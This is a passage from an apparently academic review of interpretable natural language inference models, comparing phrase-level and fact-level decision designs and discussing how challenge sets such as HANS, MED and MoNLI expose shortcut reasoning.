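The comparison between the local and combined versions is fairer because both use the same phrases and matches. The 3.6-point gap is also large relative to the variation between training runs. But only about 30 of the 100 pairs contain a contradictory phrase, with roughly 100 contradictory words in total, so a different sample could shift the contradiction scores considerably.

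The weight given to global similarity also slightly favored the phrasal model. Wu and colleagues set it to 0.6 because that value gave the best phrase scores, and the only annotated SNLI pairs they describe are the 100 used for the final results. The copying model benefited from the same choice, but the natural logic model did not. A weight of 0.4 gave the best sentence accuracy, so tuning for accuracy would have led to a different model.

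In the replication on MultiNLI, the natural logic model reached 61.28% accuracy and a mean F-score of 33.03, the copying model 75.15% and 52.27, and the combined version 79.65% and 53.93. Both measures rank the models in the same order. The experiment confirms that Wu and colleagues' model beats the baselines, but it doesn't test the reversal found on SNLI, because they didn't include the local version, which was responsible for it.

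The margin in phrase quality was also small on contradiction, where the combined version scored 52.09 and the copying model 51.72. The combined version led by more on entailment, 61.76 to 55.47, but both scores were below the 64.70 that Wu reports for labeling every word as entailment.

The thesis also reports results for the part of MultiNLI whose genres don't appear in the training data. The phrasal model's sentence accuracy there was 79.81%, almost 15 points higher than the 65.07% of an earlier version of the copying model, but their mean F-scores for phrase labels were nearly the same, at 55.76 and 55.24. Wu ran this test only once and, as before, didn't score neutral phrases.

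Wu and colleagues also gave their model's phrase pairs and labels to a small language model that writes explanations for e-SNLI. Its score for word overlap with human explanations rose from 27.75 to 29.91, while human highlights and gold labels raised it only to 27.91. The phrase pairs therefore contain useful information. But they did not test copied labels for comparison, so the benefit could come from knowing which phrases correspond rather than from correct labels.

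### GPT-3 and newer models

Wu and colleagues also prompted the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to list the phrase relations, giving it two worked examples, including the fishing-net pair. GPT-3 scored 58.00 on contradiction, well above every trained model, but only 53.75 on entailment and 16.12 on neutral, both below the floor. Its mean F-score was 42.24. The paper reports no sentence accuracy for GPT-3, so this result can't show whether accuracy and reasoning go together.

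It is also a poor guide to current language models. A model can learn only a few of the annotators' conventions about where phrases begin and when to leave one unaligned from two examples. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that newer models mark relevant spans reliably when given detailed guidelines and a fixed answer format. Its three tasks were finding errors in text generated from data, finding errors in translations, and identifying propaganda techniques, so the result doesn't carry over directly to NLI.

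No one appears to have published a rerun of the phrasal test with a model from 2025 or 2026. A rerun could use thousands of SNLI pairs from the SpanEx dataset, which Ray Choudhury and colleagues created and used to study ordinary fine-tuned classifiers.

The closest recent experiment is in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Feng and Bikakis, 2026). (This is not the Feng of the natural logic models.) The system translates each sentence into a logical formula made up of small statements, such as "dog runs." When a hypothesis statement has no exact match in the premise, a neural network either links it to a premise statement that entails or contradicts it, or makes no link. A logic solver then derives the sentence label. The network learns these links from sentence labels only.

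Feng and Bikakis compared this network with one that was trained on whole sentences and applied unchanged to the small statements. They also tested both networks on 3,600 separate pairs of statements. GPT-6 labeled these pairs, and one of the researchers reviewed the labels. SICK, in the last row, is another NLI dataset.

| Test set | Gain in sentence accuracy | Gain in accuracy on statement pairs |
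|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 27.09 points | 9.74 points |
| MultiNLI, familiar genres | 21.99 points | 1.33 points |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 22.91 points | 0.37 points |
| SICK | 11.40 points | 5.18 points |

Sentence accuracy and phrase-level reasoning both improved on every dataset, but the size of one gain is a poor predictor of the other. On the new MultiNLI genres, sentence accuracy rose from 39% to 62% while the network became hardly any better at judging how two statements relate. The network was also heavily biased toward entailment. On SNLI and MultiNLI, it recognized at least 96% of the entailing statement pairs but fewer than half of the neutral pairs.

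This mismatch doesn't prove that the network takes shortcuts. The network may have improved mainly at deciding which premise statement to use and whether to make a link at all. Both decisions affect the sentence label, but the test on separate pairs leaves them out. On SICK, the network recognized only 5% of contradictory statement pairs but 71% of contradictory sentence pairs. Part of this difference is legitimate, because when a sentence contains "not," the logical formula can produce the contradiction even if every link is an entailment.

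Feng and Bikakis state that a correct sentence label does not guarantee correct links. They examined the links behind 2,000 wrong answers and found at least one unacceptable choice in 63% of them. They did not do the same for correct answers, so it is unknown how often their system reaches the right label through wrong links.

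## What is guaranteed when the label is computed from separate decisions?

Atomic inference offers more assurance than the phrasal and natural logic models, because the network decides on each part of the input without access to the other parts. That assurance combines three claims:

- The label is traceable, meaning that it follows from the displayed decisions by a fixed rule.
- The decisions are isolated, meaning that each one used only its own part of the input.
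- The decisions are sound, meaning that each one is correct and made for a good reason.

When a fixed rule computes the label from definite decisions, the label can be traced to those decisions. To isolate the decisions, a designer has to restrict what the network receives. Neither step guarantees that the decisions are sound. In the fishing-net example, a network that receives only the premise and the words "one man" could label them a contradiction because the premise mentions several men, or because "one" happened to be common in contradictory training pairs. The display would be the same in both cases.

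### How SLR-NLI isolates its decisions

Stacey and colleagues published their span model in 2022 as SLR-NLI, short for span logical reasoning. It cuts the hypothesis after each noun phrase, so the wetsuit example becomes "a man," "in a wetsuit," "walks out of the water" and "carrying a surfboard." It also joins up to three neighboring spans into longer ones. BERT then processes the premise with one span at a time, while a mask hides the rest of the hypothesis.

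The detectors for neutral and contradictory spans each turn BERT's output into a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as a detection. At test time, the model applies the usual induction rule to these detections.

Training uses the limits that each sentence label places on its spans, as described earlier. If the label requires a neutral or contradictory span, the detector for that type should approach 1 on at least one span. If the label rules out that type, the detector should stay near 0 on every span. The neutral detector is not trained on contradictory pairs, because their label doesn't show whether any span is neutral.

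The neutral detector's output on contradictory pairs means little. It can't change a correct contradiction label, because contradiction takes priority, and the explanations shown for contradictions leave out neutral spans.

Training also uses a score that combines all the spans of a sentence. The researchers found that this score improves the span decisions, but they discard it at test time because the label could then no longer be traced to those decisions.

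SLR-NLI's sentence accuracy on SNLI is 90.33%, compared with 90.77% for an ordinary BERT classifier. With DeBERTa, a stronger network, and human highlights as extra training data, the figures are 91.48% and 91.65%. Isolated decisions therefore don't have to lower accuracy much, although the phrasal and natural logic models all stayed below 88%.

The spans may be less isolated than they seem. Stacey and colleagues write that they never train or test on full sentence pairs, but one of their example hypotheses, "The woman is young," has only two spans. Combining up to three neighboring spans would produce the whole hypothesis, unless the program makes an exception for short sentences.

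### Why long spans hide the reason

Suppose the neutral detector scores "carrying a surfboard" at 0.2 and "walks out of the water carrying a surfboard" at 0.95. The sentence is correctly labeled neutral, but a user who sees only the longer span can't tell whether the problem is the surfboard or the way the man leaves the water.

Training does little to correct this. The loss for the spans depends only on the highest detector output, which should be 1 for a neutral pair. With the longer span available, the loss is (0.95 − 1)², or 0.0025, so there is almost nothing left to improve. If the longer spans are hidden and 0.2 is the highest remaining output, the loss rises to 0.64. The model then has to find the reason in a short span. (The detector outputs are invented, but the formula is the published one.)

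The table shows what happened when Stacey and colleagues tried this.

| Version of SLR-NLI | Sentence accuracy | Span accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.33% | 84.75% |
| Longer spans hidden in 10% of examples | 90.33% | 87.91% |
| Trained with human highlights | 90.49% | 88.29% |

Hiding the spans removed about a fifth of the span errors and left sentence accuracy unchanged. It also achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement from training with human highlights, without extra annotation. However, span accuracy is measured only on spans that contain a highlighted reason, so it would miss new errors elsewhere in the hypothesis.

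Fact-checking systems have a related problem. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its system sometimes treated a statement with several parts as a single unit and judged it supported when the evidence covered only some of the parts. A separate decision is informative only if the part it covers is small.

### Isolated decisions can still be unsound

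Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each span decision is no more interpretable than the output of a standard neural network. Isolating the spans may reduce some shortcuts, such as relying on the length of the hypothesis, but a detector can still associate particular words with particular labels because those words are still in the span.

The clearest examples involve gender. When a premise mentioned a girl and "another person," the model could label "a man" as a contradiction, although the other person might be a man. When a premise mentioned a tattooed basketball player without giving a gender, the model could label "a man" as entailment. The correct phrase label is neutral in both cases.

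The display shows which words the model got wrong, and the group points out that such biases might otherwise remain hidden. Sentence accuracy might not reveal them, because if the annotators also assumed that the basketball player was a man, the gold label would be entailment and the model's mistake would count as a correct answer.

Some inferences also depend on how the parts combine. On HANS, a challenge set in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise, SLR-NLI did no better than ordinary BERT when both were trained on only 1,000 examples.

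### Splitting the premise into facts

SLR-NLI's designers doubt that it would work well on longer texts. For these, Stacey and colleagues developed FGLR (fact-generated logical reasoning), which splits the premise instead of the hypothesis. GPT-3 lists the facts in the premise, and a DeBERTa network compares each fact with the whole hypothesis. The induction rule changes accordingly:

1. If any fact contradicts the hypothesis, the label is contradiction.
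2. Otherwise, if any single fact entails the whole hypothesis, the label is entailment.
3. Otherwise, the label is neutral.

Neutral is now the default, whereas SLR-NLI defaults to entailment. The rule therefore gives neutral if the splitting step omits the premise fact that supports the hypothesis, but it can wrongly give entailment if that step omits the hypothesis's only unsupported detail.

On Adversarial NLI, a difficult dataset with premises of several sentences, FGLR scored 60.7%, compared with 58.5% for an ordinary DeBERTa classifier and 53.0% for SLR-NLI. FGLR's gain is notable because interpretable models usually lose some accuracy, but it depends on an extra fact that GPT-3 generates at test time. GPT-3 receives both the premise and the hypothesis, and the fact is meant to help decide between the labels. Without it, FGLR scores 58.4%, no better than the ordinary classifier.

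The extra fact also weakens the isolation. In one example, the hypothesis is that an album "hit number 23 in 1992." The premise gives its release date, November 1992, and its highest chart position, 23. GPT-3's original list has these as separate facts, neither of which entails the hypothesis. The extra fact puts them in one sentence. DeBERTa still judges one fact at a time, but GPT-3 has already decided which pieces of information belong together, and the display doesn't show how. (Strictly speaking, even the combined fact leaves open whether the album reached number 23 before the end of the year.)

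FGLR needs the extra facts because its rule cannot combine facts. Stacey and colleagues reviewed the facts for 100 validation examples while investigating the model's entailment errors. No single fact truly implied the whole hypothesis in 21% of cases, compared with 46% without the extra facts.

### What people found when they checked the facts

The training data have no extra facts, but the training rule still requires at least one entailing fact in every entailment pair. When no single fact entails the hypothesis, the model can satisfy the rule only by labeling a fact incorrectly. This may explain why FGLR often treated a fact as entailing the hypothesis when the fact only made the hypothesis likely.

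An appendix to the FGLR paper compares the model's fact labels with human annotations for 100 examples. The comparison includes FactAI, a baseline that applies an ordinary NLI classifier to each fact and uses the same rule. The researchers chose two training runs in which both systems had the same sentence accuracy on these examples, and left out the extra facts. The table shows F1 scores.

| Fact label | FGLR | FactAI |
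|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Neutral | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Contradiction | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Two systems with equal sentence accuracy thus made noticeably different errors. Only 24% of the facts that FGLR labeled as entailment were labeled correctly. On the full test data, FGLR without the extra facts is 3.5 points more accurate than FactAI, yet FactAI has the better average on this sample. The sample is too small to show which system labels facts better, but nothing in it suggests that FGLR's higher sentence accuracy comes with better fact labels overall.

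FactAI also reached correct labels through wrong decisions. One hypothesis is that Toronto Sun Publishing acquired the *Ottawa Sun* newspaper in the late nineties. In the premise, that purchase happened in 1988, which contradicts the hypothesis. FactAI detected this, but it also wrongly labeled another company's purchase in 2015 as a contradiction, even though a newspaper can be sold twice. The sentence label is still correct because one contradiction is enough.

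### Designs that offer only part of the guarantee

Models that look similar can provide different guarantees. Popovič and Färber built the JEDI model to select facts directly from the premise.

| Model | What determines the label | What the network can use for one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, local features | Fuzzy scores, which can disagree with the phrase labels | The two phrases |
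| Wu and colleagues, combined features | The same fuzzy scores | Both whole sentences |
| SLR-NLI | A fixed rule | The premise and one span of the hypothesis |
| FGLR | A fixed rule | The hypothesis and one fact |
| Feng and Bikakis | A logic solver | Two short statements |
| JEDI | A fixed rule and a classifier for the whole pair | Both whole sentences |

FGLR uses facts generated by GPT-3, which can invent them. JEDI avoids this weakness because its facts are passages that a user can find in the premise. But JEDI encodes the premise and hypothesis together in one pass, so the numbers for each passage can already contain information about the overall answer. The natural logic model with BERT also had this second weakness.

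JEDI's label isn't fully traceable either. A classifier first predicts a label for the whole pair. If it predicts neutral, the model stops and shows no passages. If it predicts entailment or contradiction, the model keeps that label only if at least one passage agrees. The passages can therefore block a label but can't produce one alone. Popovič and Färber call the predictions faithfully interpretable, which is too strong when a separate classifier has this much influence.

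The system of Feng and Bikakis has both a traceable label and isolated scores. Its network scores a link such as "dog runs" to "dog moves" from those two texts alone. Even so, the training method can reward a wrong link. It compares the most probable set of links with every set that differs from it by one link, and favors the most probable set that leads to the correct sentence label, without checking whether the links in that set are right.

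Developers may also give up traceability to gain accuracy. Huang splits hypotheses into facts and compares the strict induction rule with a softer one, which sums each label's probability over all facts and chooses the label with the highest total. Suppose two facts each have a 90% probability of entailment, and a third has 30% for entailment and 65% for neutral. Entailment has the highest total, so the sentence is labeled entailment even though the display shows the third fact as neutral.

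The softer rule is attractive because the strict one magnifies errors. Huang's test set has 149 hypotheses with three facts, of which 29 are entailments. The strict rule recognized only 6 of these, the softer rule 13, and a model that judged the whole hypothesis at once 20. The strict rule did find all 44 contradictions, but it also labeled 18 other pairs as contradictions. (The counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

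The model recognized 91% of entailments with a single fact but only 21% of those with three. If it were equally reliable on each of the three facts, and its errors were independent, it would recognize about 74%, so accumulated errors explain only part of the drop. Facts taken from longer hypotheses must be harder for the model, or the splitting step must introduce mistakes. Huang's "atomic-level" accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures the resulting sentence labels, not the individual facts. It is also a weak measure of multi-part reasoning, since 89% of the SNLI test hypotheses contain only one fact.

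### Studies that score the individual decisions

Srikanth and Rudinger (2025), in *NLI under the Microscope*, tested six language models from 2023 and 2024 on 1,000 SNLI pairs. Computing the label from separate judgments lowered every model's accuracy, by 2.3 to 8.5 points. GPT-4o fell from 88.5% to 81.9%. Unlike SLR-NLI, these models were not trained to judge small parts.

Some errors came from how the researchers split sentences. They used statements such as "The thing the person is eating is a sandwich," which are rare in SNLI. Splitting can also remove the link between a person in the premise and the same person in the hypothesis. In another case, where the hypothesis was that a man was riding on the sidewalk, GPT-4o wrongly decided that the statement about the sidewalk didn't follow from the hypothesis, so that statement was dropped. GPT-4o judged that the premise entailed all the remaining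 statements, although it had labeled the full pair neutral.

Srikanth and Rudinger scored individual decisions on a related task, in which a new piece of evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. One hypothesis describes a garbage man sweeping up a spill, and the new evidence is that the person is wearing a city uniform. This supports the statement that the person is a garbage man but doesn't make it more or less likely that there is a can. One of the researchers labeled the effect on each statement, about 4,000 cases in total.

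GPT-4o was right about the full hypothesis in 92.6% of cases but about the individual statements in only 77.2%. Part of the gap comes from the task, because the statements had a third possible answer, "no effect." For a more direct comparison, consider only the statements that the evidence affects most. When GPT-4o judged these correctly, it was right about the full hypothesis 96.5% of the time. When it judged them incorrectly, it was still right 75.5% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o answered the two kinds of question separately, so we can't conclude that the wrong judgments led to the right answers. But a correct overall answer is weak evidence that a model can judge the part that matters most.

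*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied rumors on Twitter. Annotators labeled 1,169 parts of 399 rumors as true, false or unverified and marked the evidence for each. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an F1 score of only 56.9 out of 100 on the parts, and a smaller network scored 45.8.

The researchers then gave each model's labels to Qwen3-14B, together with the evidence for each part, and asked for an overall verdict. The verdicts' F1 scores were 59.6 with Qwen's labels and 58.4 with the smaller network's, so the 11-point difference on the parts had almost disappeared, although the results varied a lot between runs. Akhter and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the models made. The smaller network chose "unverified" more than twice as often, which did less damage than a wrong "true" or "false." But it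 also found only 4% of the false parts, compared with 31% for Qwen, so its labels would be little help to someone looking for the false part of a rumor.

These verdicts aren't traceable, because they came from a language model rather than a fixed rule. Even with the human labels for every part, they scored only 62.7.

Language models can nevertheless follow a rule reliably. In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) instructed models to split a claim into parts, find evidence for each, judge each one and combine the results. They scored each step by hand on 40 claims for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview.

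| Step | DeepSeek-R1, no instructions | DeepSeek-R1, with instructions | QwQ, no instructions | QwQ, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right evidence | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Judging the parts | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Combining the judgments | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both models combined their judgments correctly on all 40 claims, so the errors came from earlier steps. This isn't guaranteed, since a language model could break the rule on another claim. The decisions also aren't isolated from each other, because each model works through all the parts in one continuous text.

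The scores for judging the parts may also be too high. QwQ split each claim into about three parts and judged 99% of them correctly, so at most about 3% of its claims should contain a wrong judgment. In another 5% of claims, the parts left out some of the original claim. These errors would still allow an overall accuracy above 90%, but QwQ's accuracy on the two full datasets was 72.4% and 79.8%. Either the 40 claims were unusually easy, or the two researchers who scored the steps accepted judgments that conflict with the datasets' labels.

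## Can harder test sets reveal unsound reasoning?

Scoring individual decisions is laborious because someone has to label every phrase or fact. An easier approach is to score only sentence labels, but on sentence pairs for which a known shortcut gives the wrong label. Researchers call a collection of such pairs a challenge set. The need for challenge sets in NLI became clear in 2018, when two groups showed that a model could label most SNLI pairs correctly without access to the premise.

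### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI right, while the baseline of always choosing the most common label gets only about 35% on either. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) did the same with a neural network on ten datasets. Their network beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them and reached 69.0% on SNLI.

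The clues come from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a loading dock who is selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For entailment, the worker wrote that there are "at least three people" on the dock. For neutral, the worker wrote that the woman is selling the sticks to help provide for her family, and for contradiction, that she is not taking money for them. Vague numbers appear so often with entailment, added purposes with neutral, and the word "not" with contradiction that a classifier can use them to predict the label. The instructions may have encouraged these habits, since their example about two dogs has "animals outdoors" as the entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis.

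This shortcut can also produce convincing phrase labels. "Sleeping" is a common way to contradict a caption in which people or animals are doing something. If the premise is "Two dogs are running" and the hypothesis is "Animals are sleeping," a model that treats "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction would label the word correctly without comparing it with "running." Its label would match the human one, so exposing the shortcut would require a different premise, such as one about sleeping dogs.

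Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test sets into easy pairs, which their classifier had labeled correctly, and hard pairs, which it hadn't. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. All three models had clearly learned more than the clues in the hypothesis, but the best model's overall score of 86.5% overstated how well it did without those clues.

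Removing the easy pairs doesn't remove every clue to the label. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no," the word becomes a clue to the neutral and entailment labels instead. Having a language model write the hypotheses doesn't help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only the hypothesis also score well on such data. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on those of other language models than on SNLI, which suggests that hypotheses from different models share some patterns.

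### Hypotheses that reuse the premise's words

Access to the premise creates other shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. In the MultiNLI training data, this shortcut gives the right label for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for 261. The paper introduced the HANS challenge set to test for three versions of the shortcut.

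| Shortcut: choose entailment if the hypothesis is... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| made up of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

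HANS has 30,000 pairs, which McCoy and colleagues generated from 30 sentence templates. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs, so a model that always chooses entailment scores 50%. The only other label is non-entailment, which combines neutral and contradiction.

The group tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best was BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it got about 98% of the entailments right but only 12% of the non-entailments (averaged from the published results for each template). It never labeled pairs such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor" as non-entailment. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels. Three linguists scored 97%.

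These results describe the state of the art in 2019. The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 are far more capable and probably have little trouble with sentences this simple, though this is a guess based on their performance on harder tasks, not on HANS scores. The same caution applies to the monotonicity results below, which come from models of 2019 to 2022.

The SLR-NLI model of Stacey and colleagues makes separate decisions about parts of the hypothesis, but this did not noticeably help on sentences built to defeat known shortcuts. After training on 1,000 SNLI examples and human highlights, it scored 50.00% on HANS, against 50.27% for an ordinary BERT classifier, and 59.5% on the hard SNLI pairs, against BERT's 59.3%. It did better on one part of MultiNLI, with 57.1% to BERT's 49.2%, so its design helped with some unfamiliar sentences. The training set was so small that these scores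 are weak evidence about the full model.

HANS also shows a limit of splitting the hypothesis. If "The actor danced" is split into "the actor" and "danced," the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" supports each part, since there is an actor and someone danced. A model can therefore judge both parts correctly and still get the sentence label wrong. SLR-NLI can avoid this error only through its longer spans.

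### Making a word more general or more specific

Monotonicity tests examine how words such as "all" and "not" affect an inference. An upward inference replaces a phrase with a more general one. For example, "All workers joined for a French dinner" entails "All workers joined for a dinner." A downward inference replaces a phrase with a more specific one. The same premise also entails "All new workers joined for a French dinner." A model that has only learned that specific phrases entail general ones will get the first inference right and the second wrong.

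Three datasets test this:

- HELP, which Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *HELP*, created mainly as training data, has about 36,000 automatically generated pairs, most of them downward. The group checked 500 and found 146 unnatural, such as one with the premise "You have no driving happening."
- MED, from Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019), in *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, has 5,382 pairs from crowd workers, linguistics papers and earlier test sets.
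- MoNLI, from Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, has 2,678 pairs that differ by one word. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers." Without "not," the entailment runs the other way.

On MED, BERT trained on MultiNLI got 82.7% of the upward pairs right but only 22.8% of the downward ones. BERT trained on SNLI had an even wider gap on MoNLI, scoring 94.4% on pairs without "not" and 2.2% on pairs with it. It applied the rule for ordinary sentences almost perfectly and ignored "not," yet its average score, weighted by the number of pairs, was 53.0% (calculated from the published scores), about what guessing between two labels would give.

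The training data contained few examples that could have taught the model to do otherwise. Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences, and Yanaka and colleagues found just 77 downward inferences in the MultiNLI training set.

### When the ranking changes

Feng and colleagues trained BERT, GPT-2 and their own natural logic models on SNLI and compared them on all three datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct sentence labels.

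| Model | SNLI | HELP | MED | MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.1 | 51.4 | 45.9 | 53.0 |
| GPT-2 | 89.5 | 52.1 | 44.8 | 57.5 |
| 2020 natural logic model | 81.2 | 58.2 | 52.4 | 76.8 |
| 2022 natural logic model | 87.5 | 65.9 | 66.7 | 87.8 |
| 2022 model without swapped pairs | 87.8 | 59.6 | 54.7 | 74.7 |
| 2022 model without WordNet suggestions | 87.6 | 65.0 | 64.8 | 77.3 |

BERT has the highest score on SNLI, but the 2022 model beats it by almost 35 points on MoNLI. Even the 2020 model, which scores 9 points lower than BERT on SNLI, does better on all three monotonicity tests. Someone who chose a model by its SNLI score would therefore choose BERT, which handles monotonicity inferences badly.

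The natural logic models have an advantage, however, because they use a grammar parser to determine how words such as "not" change a relation. BERT had to learn this from data that contained almost no examples of it. The comparison shows that the built-in rules help with the inferences they cover, but it doesn't show that the models choose the right relations between phrases.

The last two rows suggest that even a challenge set can rank two models in the opposite order from the quality of their reasoning steps. The version without swapped pairs had more plausible rationales and more accurate intermediate states than the version without WordNet suggestions, but it scored lower on all three monotonicity tests. A likely reason is that the model learns from swapped pairs to recognize when a phrase becomes more specific, which downward inferences require.

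### Asking related questions

Consistency tests compare a model's answers to related questions. If a model predicts that a premise entails a whole hypothesis, it should also predict that the premise entails each part.

Srikanth and Rudinger ran this check on their six language models and 1,000 SNLI pairs. A small language model first split each hypothesis into atomic statements, which contain one piece of information each. The hypothesis "two men cut grass by hand" became statements such as "There are two people," "There are two people who are men" and "The method of cutting grass is by hand." The model under test then answered three kinds of question, each in a separate prompt:

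1. Does the premise entail, contradict or leave open the whole hypothesis?
2. Does the hypothesis entail each statement? If the model says no, the test leaves that statement out.
3. Does the premise entail, contradict or leave open each remaining statement?

The answers are consistent if they obey the usual induction rule. In this example, the premise describes a father and daughter on a lawn mower. A model that labels the pair a contradiction must also label at least one statement a contradiction, such as the one about two men.

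The last column of the table gives the share of all pairs for which a model was both correct and consistent (calculated from the published percentages).

| Model | Correct label | Consistent when correct | Consistent when wrong | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8% | 86.8% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 89.6% | 74.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.7% | 89.5% | 46.3% | 78.5% |
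| Llama 3 8B | 85.2% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 75.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.2% | 85.9% | 54.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.1% | 80.4% | 46.9% | 66.0% |

Even when the label was correct, 10% to 20% of the answers conflicted with the model's own judgments about the parts. GPT-4o mini had the highest accuracy but is third in the last column. The top three are too close to rank reliably with 1,000 pairs, but GPT-3.5 is much further behind them in this column than it is in accuracy.

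Srikanth and Rudinger describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient evidence of understanding. A model that answered "neutral" to every question about the premise would be perfectly consistent. GPT-4o's wrong answers were consistent three-quarters of the time, so it often made the same mistake about a part and about the whole. But some inconsistencies come from awkward or badly split statements rather than the model's reasoning.

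SNLI is not a demanding test of this kind because most of its hypotheses contain a single fact. Combining separate decisions lowered the accuracy of Huang's four small models by only 0.6 to 0.8 points.

Another version of the test uses the same fact in different situations. Srikanth and Rudinger returned to the task in which new evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and grouped 1,761 examples by the statement that the evidence affects most. For "The people are tall," one example mentions long legs that step across several logs, and another, people who can easily touch the top of a train. Every model got the train example right, but several got the log example wrong.

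The score is the probability that a model gets two examples about the same statement both right or both wrong. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, but at its 92.6% accuracy on this task, random errors would give about 86% (0.926² + 0.074²). The score therefore mostly reflects accuracy, and the individual failures are more informative than the score itself.

### What a failure establishes

A systematic failure is strong evidence of unsound reasoning. BERT scored 2.2% on the negated MoNLI pairs, which is so far below chance that we can infer it treats a sentence with "not" like one without it. A score near 50% is much less informative unless researchers report results for the two labels separately, as McCoy and colleagues did for HANS.

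A wrong label doesn't show where an interpretable model made its error. The model may have labelled a phrase incorrectly, matched the wrong phrases or split the sentence badly. Its rule may also be unsuitable, as with "the actor" and "danced." Wu and colleagues' objection to ordinary sentence accuracy also applies to HANS, MED and MoNLI, which give only one label per sentence pair. These test sets can reveal an error, but finding the faulty step requires phrase labels or a close look at the display.

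The gold label can also be stricter than ordinary human judgment. When Yanaka and colleagues created sentence pairs for MED, all three crowd workers agreed with the label derived from logic in only 22% of cases. The crowdsourced part of MED uses only the pairs with full agreement, so its labels match human judgment better than this figure suggests. But a model that fails on a less carefully filtered test set may be reading the sentences as most people do.

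### What a pass establishes

Passing a harder test set shows that a model does not rely heavily on the shortcut the set was built to expose. The model may still rely on another shortcut, especially if it was trained on similar examples.

McCoy and colleagues showed this by adding HANS-like examples to the training data. Most of their models then did very well on HANS. But when they left some templates out of training, BERT's accuracy on one of them fell from 100% to 0%. It no longer recognized that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors." The added examples included passive sentences that did not entail their hypotheses, so BERT had probably learned to reject the hypothesis whenever the premise was passive. BERT did well on other templates left out of training, so it had learned more than the individual templates.

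Adding HELP to BERT's training data had a similar effect on MED:

| Type of inference in MED | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on MultiNLI and HELP |
|---|---|---|
| All upward | 82.7% | 76.0% |
| All downward | 22.8% | 70.3% |
| Upward, because two reversals cancel out | 74.2% | 28.7% |
| Downward, with "or" | 80.4% | 40.6% |

Overall accuracy rose from 44.7% to 71.6%, but BERT became much worse at sentences such as "Every cook who is not a tall man ran," which entails "Every cook who is not a man ran." "Every" and "not" each reverse the direction of the inference, so the reversals cancel out and "tall man" can be replaced with the more general "man." BERT seems to have learned to reverse its answer when such words appear, without accounting for how they interact.

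MoNLI is easier to pass in this way because, as *Supporting Context Monotonicity Abstractions in Neural NLI Models* (2021) points out, "not" is the only word in it that reverses an inference. A model could learn to reverse its answer whenever a sentence contains "not," but this rule would fail on "The man who is not smiling is holding flowers," which still entails that he is holding plants.

Geiger and colleagues tried to rule out memorization by training models on some of the negated pairs and testing them on others that used different substituted words. BERT's accuracy rose to 90.0%, and its SNLI score hardly changed. But a simple model that ignores word order reached 95.5% on the same test, while its SNLI score fell from 78.9% to 65.9%. Every added training pair and every test pair contained "not," so a model could score well by reversing all its answers. Geiger and colleagues call success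 on this test weak evidence about how a model works inside, and they then changed BERT's internal states directly.

Interpretable models can have the same problem. Feng and colleagues trained their 2022 model on 3,270 monotonicity examples and tested it on new combinations of the same elements. It had to infer, for instance, that "No dogs run" entails "No small dogs run." It scored 95.1%, compared with 69.2% for BERT, but its accuracy fell to 61.5% when the test sentences began with an irrelevant phrase such as "Near the shore." The added phrase did not change the correct answers, so the original score overstated what the model had learned.

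HANS, MED and MoNLI have been public for years, so their sentences may be in the training data of any recent language model. A high score could then come partly from having been trained on the answers.

### Is passing enough tests all there is to reasoning?

One could reply that these problems only call for more tests. If a model labels enough varied examples correctly, perhaps that is all "reasoning" means. We also judge other people's reasoning largely by their answers, without examining their brains.

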